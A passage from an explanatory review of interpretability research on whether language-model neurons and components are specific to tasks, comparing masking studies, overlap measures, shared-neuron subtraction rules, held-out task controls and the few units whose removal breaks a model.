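| **ARC Challenge mask** | 10% | 10% | 50% | 60% |

A mask that harms performance on most tasks would produce a row of large drops, and a benchmark that is sensitive to most masks would produce a column of them. In this example, the large drops form two blocks, one for sums and one for science questions. Two studies from 2026 measured real matrices, one with six tasks and one with 46.

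### Six tasks, with large parts and single neurons

Li and Subramani tested five models, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six short tasks. Four were two-digit addition, true/false logic, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. In the fifth, CopyColors, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in the prompt. The sixth, indirect object identification (IOI), uses sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a book to", where the next word should be "Tom".

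They built the matrix once by masking components, meaning attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and once by masking individual neurons. They also compared two attribution methods. EAP-IG is attribution patching with the slope averaged over several points. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the same difference in activation by a gradient computed under modified rules, which preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next. The average specificity gaps, in percentage points, were:

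| | EAP-IG, zeros | EAP-IG, averages | RelP, zeros | RelP, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Components** | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| **Neurons** | 29.4 | 36.1 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The contrast between components and neurons holds for both attribution methods and both replacement values. With EAP-IG and zeros as the replacement value, the average neuron gap is positive in all five models, from 19.9 points in Llama-3.2-3B to 43.5 in Qwen3-4B. The average component gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points, while the other three range from −1.0 to 1.1.

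The neuron gap can be large even when masking also does substantial damage to other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, masking a task's own neurons removed all accuracy on addition and 55–72% of it on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Masking another task's neurons removed 26–31% on these four tasks, on average. The neurons were much more important for their own task than for others, but they would not meet a definition of "task-specific" that requires a minimal effect on other tasks.

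### Why large parts looked general

The component gap may be tiny partly because the masks were so large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are feed-forward blocks. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of components on each example, and with EAP-IG these were mostly feed-forward blocks. The resulting addition mask contained about 24 of the 26. A model with so few working feed-forward blocks would probably fail every task, whichever task the mask came from. The two remaining blocks are also too few to form a random control of the same type and size.

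Smaller component masks were sometimes more specific. When Li and Subramani selected only the top 1% of components, the addition mask was specific in most models. When they selected 5% or more, performance in most cases dropped nearly as much on other tasks as on the mask's own task. Some components may still be specialised, but a mask covering most of a model's feed-forward blocks is a poor way to find them.

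Li and Subramani also tested whether the parts exclusive to one task were more specific than the parts shared between tasks. They used only components selected on every example, and split each pair of masks into a shared part and two exclusive parts. Masking the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Masking the exclusive parts generally harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more, but masking the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. They couldn't repeat this test with neurons because almost no neuron was selected on every example.

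### Neurons that change from example to example

Few neurons recur across even half the examples of a task. The median share that did was 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with RelP, compared with 88.6% and 78.4% for components. A model with 240,000 neurons would have 24,000 in the top 10% for one addition problem, and perhaps fewer than 1,000 of those would be in the addition mask.

This can make a mask miss the neurons the model uses for the task. That seems to have happened with IOI, where masking the task's own neurons did no damage. Li and Subramani investigated a similar failure in Gemma 2 2B, using features extracted from the model's activations. Masking the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but masking the top features for each sentence divided the probability of the correct name by at least 160,000.

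They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from one sentence to the next. If the same is true of neurons, the IOI mask did no damage because a single fixed mask can't capture the neurons that are important for IOI, not because there are none. A varied benchmark like ARC might have the same problem, with different neurons mattering for questions about comets and questions about cells.

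### How much the masks overlap

To measure how similar two masks are, researchers usually use the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of neurons in both masks by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Li and Subramani measured how much neuron masks for different tasks overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no neurons in common) to 1 (identical masks). The overlap was at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, whose masks overlapped by between 0.35 and 0.56, depending on the model and attribution method.

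These figures are hard to interpret when the masks differ in size. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that the overlap can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one. Here that limit can be very low. With EAP-IG in Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge mask had about 170 neurons and the CopyColors mask about 6,900, so the overlap would be only 0.025 even if every ARC Challenge neuron were also in the CopyColors mask.

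The two ARC masks overlapped almost as much as their sizes allowed. The ARC Easy mask had about 460 neurons and the ARC Challenge mask had 173, so the overlap could be at most 173/460, or 0.38. The actual overlap was at least 0.35, which means that roughly 95% of the ARC Challenge neurons were also in the ARC Easy mask.

Differences in mask size also affect how to interpret the specificity gaps. Masking fewer than 200 ARC Challenge neurons did more damage on ARC Challenge than the other tasks' masks did on average. This is stronger evidence of specificity because most of those masks were far larger. The gap for CopyColors is weaker evidence, since its mask was the largest of the six and might do more damage on any task.

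Two tasks can use related mechanisms even when the parts selected for them overlap little. Hanna and colleagues selected connections between components for ten tasks in five models, then ran each selected set by itself on the other tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks of linguistic form, such as grammar, and 0.11 between a task of form and a task such as recalling a capital city, so overlap barely distinguished form tasks from the others. But the sets selected for one form task performed better on other form tasks than on tasks of reasoning or knowledge.

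### Two methods, mostly different neurons

EAP-IG and RelP often disagreed about which units matter. Their component masks for the same task and model had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's component masks for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Switching from EAP-IG to RelP therefore changed the component mask more, on average, than switching tasks did.

For neurons, the two methods' masks for the same task overlapped by 0.16 on average, which is low but still higher than the near-zero overlap between most pairs of tasks. Both methods' masks also reduced accuracy on their own task much more than random masks did, with an average difference of about half the intact model's accuracy.

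Calling either method's selection *the* addition neurons or *the* ARC neurons would therefore be misleading, because a task probably depends on many more neurons than one mask contains, and each method finds some of them. For the same reason, a small cross-task drop may not mean that two tasks use separate neurons. Masking the addition neurons that EAP-IG found might leave ARC performance intact even if ARC needs the addition neurons that EAP-IG missed. Running the test with two attribution methods, as Li and Subramani did, is a useful precaution against this.

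### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues used larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and many more tasks. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains that correspond to separate networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and code. In a physical task, the model might have to judge whether a rubber duck floats, and in a social one, how Ali feels after losing a competition.

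For each task, researchers masked the top 0.1% of neurons and tested the models on other tasks. Across six models, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones.

The average is mostly about formal reasoning. Of the 46 tasks, 20 are formal, and these supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight would lower the 25.9-point average to about 19. The results for each domain, in percentage points, were:

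| Domain | Tasks | Drop from masks in the same domain | Drop that its masks cause in other domains | Drop that other domains' masks cause in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The third and last columns show how different masks affect the same tasks. The difference is large for formal reasoning and language, and smaller but still clear for physical reasoning. Social tasks lost 7.9 points under social masks and 3.7 under the others, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.146). The evidence for social neurons is therefore much weaker than one would conclude from the overall average.

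Within each model, all the masks contained the same number of neurons, so mask size can't explain these differences, but the choice of replacement value might. The main runs replaced each masked neuron's activation with its activation on an altered version of the target problem. If the two activations are almost the same, the replacement does no harm even when the model depends on that neuron. Cross-domain drops could look small for this reason alone.

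The runs that set neurons to zero don't have this problem. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, zeroing a language task's neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points in other domains. The separation remains, though the damage within the domain is much smaller. Zeroing a social reasoning task's neurons lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points within the domain and 0.6 points outside it, so those neurons can hardly be essential to social reasoning.

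### More overlap than chance

Han and colleagues' masks also overlapped more within domains than across them, by 12.9% against 3.0%. To judge these figures, it helps to know what two random masks would share. If each contains a fraction $p$ of the model's $N$ neurons, they share about $p^2N$ neurons, so the overlap is roughly

$$J \approx \frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

Two random masks that each cover 0.1% of neurons would have an expected overlap of 0.05%. Mistral-Small-24B, the smallest model in the study, has about 1.31 million neurons, so each mask contains 1,311, and two random masks would share one or two. An overlap of 12.9% corresponds to about 300 shared neurons, and 3.0% to about 76.

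Tasks from different domains therefore share many more neurons than chance would predict. This is probably partly because the selected neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers, which makes chance overlap more likely. But even if all of them came from a fifth of the layers, two random masks would share only six or seven neurons. Some neurons seem to matter across domains, although most of each mask is different.

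Even within a domain, two masks of this size would share fewer than a quarter of their neurons. Yet masking one formal task's neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32 points on average. The shared neurons may be especially important, or neurons in only one of the masks may matter for both tasks.

### Could similar wording explain it?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Masks for tasks in the same domain might overlap because the neurons respond to these topics, without doing any reasoning.

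Han and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they repeated the selection in GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model that can do the language tasks but almost none of the others. Its masks overlapped more within domains than across them, but the effect was weaker than in any large model and became very small when the researchers removed the language tasks. GPT-2 can presumably distinguish words about people from words about objects, so such topic differences don't automatically create separate groups of neurons. But a much larger model might represent topics in more detail, so this comparison can't entirely rule out that topic differences explain the effect.

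In a second, more direct test of wording, they measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning. They then sorted the tasks into four groups, by neuron overlap and by each measure of wording, and checked how well the groups matched the domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best measure of wording, sentence embeddings, scored 0.39. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than their similarity in wording predicted, whichever measure they used.

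These tests measure overlap between masks, not the damage that masking causes. They also can't fully exclude an effect of format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, in which two worked examples are followed by a problem that the model must answer with a one-word label such as "floats" or "sinks". Attribution patching should exclude neurons that respond only to the template, because the template is identical in both versions of a problem, but it could still select neurons involved in choosing between two labels. In the other two physical tasks, Newton and PROST, the model chooses between objects. If masks from the seven labelling tasks also damage performance on these two, that would be better evidence for physical-reasoning neurons than damage among the seven. Han and colleagues' matrix already contains the cells needed to check this.

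### Choosing neurons by their activity

AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units differently and got less consistent results. They didn't estimate each unit's effect on the answer, but looked for units that were more active in one condition than in another, as neuroscientists do to locate networks in the brain. Comparing sentences with strings of non-words worked well for language. Zeroing the units selected this way, 0.125% of the total, noticeably lowered scores on three language benchmarks across ten models, while zeroing random units had little effect.

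For reasoning, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found signs of specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind in four.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 11 language models and added a cross-task test. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the units selected with arithmetic hurt performance more than zeroing those selected with theory-of-mind stories. On a maths benchmark, zeroing the least active units hurt performance more than zeroing the most active ones. So greater activity during a task poorly predicted whether the model needed a unit.

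Even the language result doesn't establish specificity. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't understand the question, so it can't do any task posed in words. But masking the language neurons that Han and colleagues identified hardly affected other domains. The methods probably explain much of this difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which differ in almost everything that makes text meaningful, while Han and colleagues used language problems that differ in a detail such as "key" or "keys". The neurons found this second way may handle grammatical choices that a reasoning task rarely depends on.

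Hanna and colleagues suggest that zeroing the language units might do damage because their activations are unusually large, whether or not the units have anything to do with language. A few units in a layer can have activations up to 20 times as large as the others, so a search for large differences in activity is likely to find them. Even storing these units' values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. Random units are a weak control because few of them would have such large activations.

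### What counts as a related task

Han and colleagues take damage to a related task as support for the idea of a formal-reasoning system, because it shows that neurons selected on one arithmetic task also matter for another. The same damage counts as evidence against specificity under Li and Subramani's specificity gap, because that measure averages all the other tasks together.

In the invented matrix at the start, each task's specificity gap is

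$$60 - \frac{50 + 10 + 10}{3} \approx 37 \text{ points}$$

If the two ARC tasks were replaced by two more kinds of sum, and all the cross-task drops were 50%, the gap for sums in digits would be only 10 points, even though the neurons and their effect on sums in digits would be the same. An average specificity gap therefore depends on how many related tasks the researchers included.

A positive gap can also appear when no neurons are specific to a single task. If the own-task drops in the matrix were 50% instead of 60%, the digits mask would harm both kinds of sum equally, and the ARC Easy mask would harm both sets of science questions equally. Every task's gap would still be about 27 points, because two of the three other tasks are unrelated. Han and colleagues leave out the diagonal, so their comparison would be 50% within domains and 10% across them whether the own-task drops were 50%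 or 60%.

They leave out the drop on a task when its own neurons are masked, because they expect one and because their question is about domains. An advantage is that they never score a mask on the questions used to select it. Their results can show that sums in digits and sums in words depend on some of the same neurons, and that these neurons matter less for grammar. But without the own-task drops, we can't tell whether the neurons for sums in digits matter more for those sums than for sums in words.

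Li and Subramani do measure own-task drops, but only the two ARC tasks in their set are closely related. ARC Easy is just one of the five other tasks in the ARC Challenge average, so a large gap between the own-task drop and that average could reflect neurons that serve both ARC tasks. That seems likely in Gemma 2 2B, where nearly all the ARC Challenge neurons are also ARC Easy neurons. It would be more informative to compare the damage that the two ARC masks do on ARC Challenge, which the five-task average doesn't show.

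A similar problem affects the formal domain in Han and colleagues' study, which combines nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven code tasks. Much of the 32-point drop could come from pairs of tasks as similar as the same operation written in digits and in words. Comparing arithmetic with logic and code would be a stricter test of whether arithmetic neurons exist, and closer to comparing GSM8K with ARC. GSM8K and ARC each draw on more than one domain, and this comparison would also avoid having to assign either of them to just one.

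## Removing neurons that several tasks share

A mask that lowers every score may contain some neurons that all the tasks need and others that only one task needs. A common remedy is to exclude from the mask any neurons that also rank highly for other tasks.

Some earlier work did not remove shared neurons. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2024) zeroed the top 10% of neurons for each task in Llama-2-7b. The average score on six classification tasks fell from 87.7 to 76.0, but only to 84.8 when random neurons were zeroed, so they called the selected neurons task-specific. Zeroing general-purpose neurons could have caused the same drop. In the same year, Christ and colleagues introduced MathNeuro, a method that does subtract shared neurons, and several teams have since done something similar.

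### Two ways to subtract

Suppose researchers select five neurons for each of three tasks:

| Task | Selected neurons | Left after removing neurons selected for all three tasks | Left after removing neurons selected for any other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| **ARC** | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 3, 6, 7 | 7 |
| **Translation** | 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 | 6, 8, 9 | 8, 9 |

If $M_G$, $M_A$ and $M_T$ are the three original masks, the two reduced masks for GSM8K are

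$$M_G \setminus (M_A \cap M_T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M_G \setminus (M_A \cup M_T)$$

The intersection rule, on the left, removes only neurons 1 and 2. The union rule removes every shared neuron and leaves the task-only neurons.

Neuron 3 may help with reasoning that both GSM8K and ARC require. The intersection rule keeps it in both masks, so applying either mask can still hurt performance on the other task. The union rule removes it from both masks, which makes the two tasks look more separate than they are. Adding more tasks widens the difference between the rules, because fewer neurons appear in every mask and more appear in at least one other.

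### Seven tasks in seven models

Onami and colleagues used the intersection rule. They removed the units that were in the top 0.5% for all seven of their tasks, which left in any unit selected for six tasks or fewer. The table gives the number they removed and the damage that the full masks had done before the removal:

| Model | Units in each mask | Units in all seven masks | Effect of the full masks |
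|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 (5.7%) | Nearly every score close to zero |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 (5.6%) | Nearly every score close to zero |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,570 | 2,055 (36.9%) | Nearly every score close to zero, except under the GSM8K mask |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (19.6%) | Nearly every score close to zero, except under the GSM8K and LexGLUE masks |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 9,338 | 1,310 (14.0%) | Damage mostly to the mask's own task |
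| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 4,945 | 359 (7.3%) | Damage mostly to the mask's own task |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | Damage mostly to the mask's own task |

After the shared neurons were removed, the masks in the first four models also damaged mainly their own tasks. Onami and colleagues conclude that every model they studied has "genuinely task-specific neurons", and that some also have neurons with a general role in all tasks.

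The number of common units poorly predicts which models collapse. Common units make up a larger share of the masks in Gemma-3-12B-it than in either Qwen3 model, but only the Qwen3 models lost nearly all their performance under every mask.

The Llama results also make it unlikely that every task needs the common units. All seven Llama masks contain the same 2,055 common units, yet the GSM8K mask left the other six tasks intact. If every task needed those units, that mask should have ruined every task. The model seems able to do without either the common units or the rest of the MedQA mask, for example, but not both. The same argument applies to Olmo's 1,078 common units.

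Another possibility is that removing the shared units worked simply by making the masks smaller. In Llama, it left 3,515 units, or about 0.32% of the total. Onami and colleagues also tested masks of the top 0.3%, which provide a rough control for size. In seven cases they name, such a mask harmed only its own task: LEXam and PIQA in Qwen3-8B, PIQA in Qwen3-14B, GSM8K and translation in GPT-OSS-20B, and translation in Gemma-4-E4B-it and Olmo. None of these cases is in Llama, even though the 0.3% masks were slightly smaller than those left after removing the shared units. In Qwen3-8B, removing 316 shared units produced more masks that harmed only their own task than dropping the roughly 2,200 lowest-ranked units from each mask did. The shared units therefore seem to matter more than their number suggests.

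A stricter control would remove 316 units that score as highly as the 316 common ones but appear in only a few masks. A simpler test, which Onami and colleagues don't report, would be to mask only the common units. With masks of the top 1%, scores dropped to nearly zero on all tasks, probably because masks that large include many generally important units.

### Lost skills and unreadable answers

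With the PIQA units masked, six of the seven models scored at most 2.3% on PIQA, where guessing would score about 50%. These scores, like Qwen3-8B's zero, probably mean the models had stopped giving readable answers.

Some of the models seem to have had this problem before any masking. Gemma-4-E4B-it initially scored 0.76% on PIQA, so masking its PIQA units could barely lower the score. GPT-OSS-20B initially scored 11.21%, and masking its PIQA units raised the score to 23.07%. Neither result supports the claim that these models have PIQA-specific neurons.

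Random masks reveal the same problem on other benchmarks. In 19 of the study's 49 combinations of model and task, the model scored higher with random units masked than with none. The gain exceeded ten points in 13 of these, ten of them on legal benchmarks, the study's main subject. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 14.20% to 43.60% on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams. Masking random units can't add knowledge of Swiss law, so the intact model's score probably understated its ability. This also makes it unclear how much a mask lowers accuracy on its own task. The LEXam mask lowered accuracy to 1.40%, which is 13 points below the intact model but 42 points below the randomly masked one.

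Unreadable answers could also produce the apparently clean results after the subtraction. Each benchmark has its own prompt and expected answer format. If a mask disrupts only the format that PIQA expects, the PIQA score will drop sharply without affecting the other scores, even if the model's physical common sense is intact.

### Law in three countries

Onami and colleagues used three legal benchmarks to test whether different tasks can share a skill. LexEval covers Chinese law, the part of LexGLUE they used covers US cases, and LEXam covers Swiss exams. In both Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, they found that each legal task's mask tended weakly to lower scores on the other two. The legal masks also overlapped relatively strongly in every model except the two Qwen3 models.

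The overlap could come from neurons that help with legal reasoning in any country, but neurons that handle multiple-choice questions might explain much of it. All three legal benchmarks are multiple-choice, as are MedQA and PIQA, whose masks also overlapped substantially with the legal ones in four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the legal masks overlapped substantially with those for GSM8K, which isn't multiple-choice.

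The union rule would have removed any neurons that serve all three legal benchmarks, along with the evidence for a general legal skill. Researchers looking for neurons specific to a whole domain should therefore remove only those that tasks outside the domain also use.

### Masking each shared group

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) masked the shared and task-only neurons separately to find out what the removed neurons did, which subtraction alone doesn't show. They studied two models that process both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on four tasks that used the same photographs. The models had to answer a question about the image, transcribe text in a marked box, write a caption, or judge whether a given caption fits. The last task is a form of retrieval, because the judgements rank a pool of captions. Because every task used the same images, differences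 in subject matter can't explain differences between the masks.

The team scored each neuron by how much it directly promotes the correct answer and how far this contribution falls when they disrupt attention heads that the task relies on. They took the top 1% of neurons for each task and divided them into 15 groups, one for each possible combination of tasks. The table gives some of the drops in LLaVA's score, as percentages of the intact model's score. Negative numbers mean the score rose.

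| Masked group | Questions | Transcription | Captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions only** | 5.90 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| **Transcription only** | −0.50 | 6.50 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| **Captions only** | 0.50 | −2.00 | 6.20 | −0.20 |
| **Retrieval only** | 0.30 | −2.30 | −2.70 | 2.72 |
| **Questions and retrieval** | 10.70 | not tested | not tested | 6.30 |
| **Questions, transcription and captions** | 1.40 | 3.10 | 14.30 | not tested |
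| **All four tasks** | 1.40 | 0.20 | 3.90 | 1.20 |

In both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, each task's score fell more under its own task-only mask than under the other three task-only masks. But masking the task-only neurons caused only a small part of the drop that the full masks caused, even though most selected neurons in the study were task-only. Masking the whole top 1% of neurons for questions lowered LLaVA's score by 27.3%, while masking just the question-only neurons lowered it by 5.9%.

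Masking the most damaging shared group did more harm than masking the task-only neurons on all four tasks in both models. Random masks of the same size as that shared group did much less harm. In LLaVA, neurons selected for both questions and retrieval were the most damaging shared group to mask for each of those tasks. Masking the neurons selected for all four tasks did relatively little damage, so Wang and colleagues argue that tasks share neurons in particular combinations rather than through one set common to all of them. But the groups differ in size, and the random controls match only the most damaging one, so these results don't show how important each neuron in the four-task group is.

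Wang and colleagues tested each shared group of neurons only on the tasks that had selected it, so results for the other tasks are missing. If masking the question-and-retrieval neurons also lowered the caption score by 10%, those neurons would be more general than their label implies.

Several task-only masks improved scores on other tasks. In Qwen2.5-VL, masking the caption-only neurons raised the transcription score by 3.8%. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that something similar can happen when two aims conflict in models that score chatbot answers. Masking the harmlessness neurons of a model trained to reward harmless answers lowered its accuracy by 12 points on harmlessness tasks and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Averaging such gains with drops on other tasks can make a mask appear to have little effect,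 so researchers should report them separately.

Wang and colleagues also examined which words each group of neurons promotes. The retrieval-only neurons promoted words like "Yes" and "Match", and the transcription-only neurons promoted words like "transcribe" and "text". The shared groups promoted words describing the picture's contents. If this holds more widely, subtracting the shared neurons may leave mostly neurons for the form of the answer and remove those that contribute more to solving the task. With only one example per task, the evidence is very weak, but it fits the concern about answer formats in the legal study.

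Changing how much two tasks overlap gave a better-supported result. Captioning initially depended most on the neurons it shared with both question answering and transcription, perhaps because many of the photographs contain writing. When the researchers covered the writing, masking those neurons lowered LLaVA's caption score by 4.4% instead of 14.3%, while masking the neurons shared only by captioning and question answering lowered it by 11% instead of 5%. Qwen2.5-VL showed the same switch.

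### Replacing the removed neurons

Subtracting shared neurons makes masks smaller and often unequal in size. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons* avoids this by replacing the removed neurons with the next ones in each task's ranking. Its method, NeuronLLM, selects "good" neurons that help with a task and "bad" ones that hinder it. To damage performance on a task, the researchers zero the good neurons and double the activations of the bad ones. They used three models and four tasks: naming types of entity, splitting sentences into phrases, judging sentiment, and common-sense reasoning.

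*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* reports that intervening on 100 shared neurons in Llama 2-7B lowered accuracy on all four tasks by 32% to 47% of its original value. Intervening on 100 neurons chosen for each task lowered it by 35% to 67%, so the shared neurons had much of the same effect. When the researchers removed the shared neurons from each task's list and refilled it to 100, accuracy fell mainly on that list's own task. All four tasks used four-option questions, so some of the shared neurons may simply have helped the model choose a letter.

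Another experiment on the same model shows that neurons listed for only one task can still strongly affect other tasks. Boosting the good common-sense neurons and silencing the bad ones raised accuracy on common-sense questions by 10.7% but lowered it on sentiment by 18.3%, even though the lists contained no shared neurons. The large drop may be partly because this intervention used 500 neurons instead of 100.

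### The filter helps to produce the result

Removing neurons that matter for the comparison tasks makes small drops on those tasks less surprising. Suppose every neuron in a model works for both GSM8K and ARC, and researchers select those with a score of at least 10 on a task. There are 900 neurons that score 12 on both tasks, 50 that score 11 on GSM8K and 9 on ARC, and 50 with the reverse scores. If the damage from a mask is proportional to the sum of its neurons' scores, the GSM8K mask does this much damage:

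| | Damage on GSM8K | Damage on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| **All 950 selected neurons** | 11,350 | 11,250 |
| **The 50 task-only neurons** | 550 | 450 |

The full mask does less than 1% more damage on GSM8K than on ARC. Removing the shared neurons from the mask raises the difference to 22%, even though the model has no neurons that work for just one task. This happens because the neurons left in the mask are the few whose scores differ most between tasks.

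A very small cross-task drop would still be informative because filtering out shared neurons doesn't guarantee one. The ARC damage in this example is far from zero, and NeuronLLM also has side effects. But the drop has to be interpreted with the filter in mind, because researchers have already excluded the neurons most likely to cause damage on the comparison task.

This circularity is strongest under the union rule, which Wang and colleagues and NeuronLLM use. It is weaker in Onami and colleagues' study, because a neuron that matters for MedQA stays in the GSM8K mask unless it was also selected for every other task. Han and colleagues avoid the problem because they found small drops across domains without removing shared neurons from the mask.

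Filtering also can't remove neurons for a general function that the comparison tasks don't use. For example, a GSM8K mask might contain 500 neurons for understanding text, 300 for writing long chains of reasoning on any subject, and 200 for arithmetic. If the comparison tasks are translation and short multiple-choice questions, the filter may remove only the first 500. Masking the other 500 would lower the GSM8K score but not the scores on the comparison tasks, so researchers might call all 500 maths neurons even though 300 of them are for general reasoning.

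### A third task that the filter never used

The remedy is to score the filtered mask on a third task not used to select or filter the neurons. In the example above, a long logic puzzle without arithmetic would reveal the 300 reasoning neurons. It also helps to hold out a second maths benchmark. If the neurons are for maths, masking them should lower that score but not the logic score. If neither score drops, the neurons may be specific to GSM8K's format or wording.

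MathNeuro comes closest to this design, although it deletes individual weights instead of neurons. Christ and colleagues score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input and adding up the results over 500 questions. They then take the top-ranked weights for GSM8K and exclude any that also rank at the top for one other benchmark, either MMLU or RACE, a reading comprehension test. In Llama 3.2 1B, they started with the top 15% of weights in each layer and ended with less than 2% of the model's weights, so most of the important maths weights were also important for the other benchmark.

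The researchers tested the result on both MMLU and RACE, only one of which they had used as the filter, and on eight unseen tasks. Deleting the weights that remained after filtering removed most of the models' ability on three other maths benchmarks, but mostly preserved performance on tasks such as choosing a sensible continuation of a story or working out what a pronoun refers to. One of the eight, a dialogue test called MuTual, was uninformative because the models seemed to be guessing no matter which weights the researchers deleted.

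This is much stronger evidence than a small drop on the filtering task. Still, none of the unseen non-maths tasks requires a long chain of reasoning, so the deleted weights could support step-by-step reasoning in general. In sample answers, the damaged model failed to produce useful steps for a GSM8K problem but still answered other questions coherently. One of the unseen maths benchmarks, MathQA, is multiple-choice and doesn't require a long written solution, which is some evidence that the weights do more than produce long answers.

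The other filtering studies lack a proper third task. NeuronLLM and the study by Onami and colleagues both used the same tasks for selection, filtering and testing. Wang and colleagues repeated their masking on new datasets, but these involve the same four kinds of task. Their published numbers also seem to contain an error. On the new data, the reported drops for the most damaging shared groups are 36.50%, 21.00%, 24.80% and 5.35%, exactly the drops that the full masks caused in Qwen2.5-VL on the original images. The new-data results are not safe to rely on until the researchers explain the match.

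Onami and colleagues could test on held-out tasks without collecting new data. They could find the common units using six of the seven tasks, remove them from those six masks, and test the masks on the seventh task. Repeating this with each task held out would show whether the damage stays confined to each mask's own task when the held-out task isn't used to choose which units to remove.

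## Where the check cannot separate specialised from general neurons

Researchers can use held-out questions, masks of equal size, matched random masks and a third task, and still misread the result. Accuracy drops depend on how the whole network responds to masking as well as on what the masked neurons do. Masking a few units can lower accuracy on every task, whatever else is in the mask. Unmasked neurons can also compensate for the masked ones, so a task may appear not to use neurons that it normally uses.

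### A few units that every task depends on

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* identifies the three neurons whose removal made Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer with a jumble of characters. The researchers look for the smallest set of neurons that breaks a model. They add noise to the model's input 100 times and rank its neurons by how much their activations change. Starting from the top of the ranking, they mask one additional neuron at a time until perplexity is at least ten times its original value.

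Masking between 3 and 45 units was enough to break each of the 21 models tested. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, masking three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.9 to about 22,000. When asked for the capital of France, this model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one of the units masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three. The three largest models' scores fell to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of maths, science, code and factual questions.

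One such unit doesn't ruin a mask by itself. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has four of them, and the researchers masked every combination:

| Units masked | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1.6 million |

If a mask already contains three of the four neurons, the result depends mainly on whether it also contains the fourth, and the thousands of other neurons in the mask have little effect. Suppose the GSM8K mask has all four and the ARC mask has three. The GSM8K mask would then reduce both scores to the floor, while the ARC mask might harm only ARC. If both masks had all four, either one would reduce both scores to the floor, even in a model whose other neurons specialise clearly in maths or science.

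Matched random masks do not reveal this, because the chance that a random 0.5% of units includes four particular ones is about $0.005^4$, or less than one in a billion.

Most of these units are single entries in the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, not neurons in the sense used here, so a mask made only of intermediate units can't contain them. The problem applies most directly to studies like that of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose units are the outputs of whole layers. Masking intermediate units is much less harmful, but it can still damage the model. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, masking the 10 or 100 top-ranked ones raised perplexity only from 13.5 to 16.5, but masking 1,000 raised it to 498. The paper describes this kind of damage as mild, although a 37-fold rise is well past its own threshold for a collapse. A thousand units are less than half a percent of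 that model's neurons, about the size of the mask that Onami and colleagues used.

It is also hard to predict whether an attribution method will select the fragile units. In the 70B-class models, masking up to 1,000 units with the largest gradients did limited damage, and masking the most active units did more. Gradient-times-activation combines the two quantities, so it may or may not select the fragile units.

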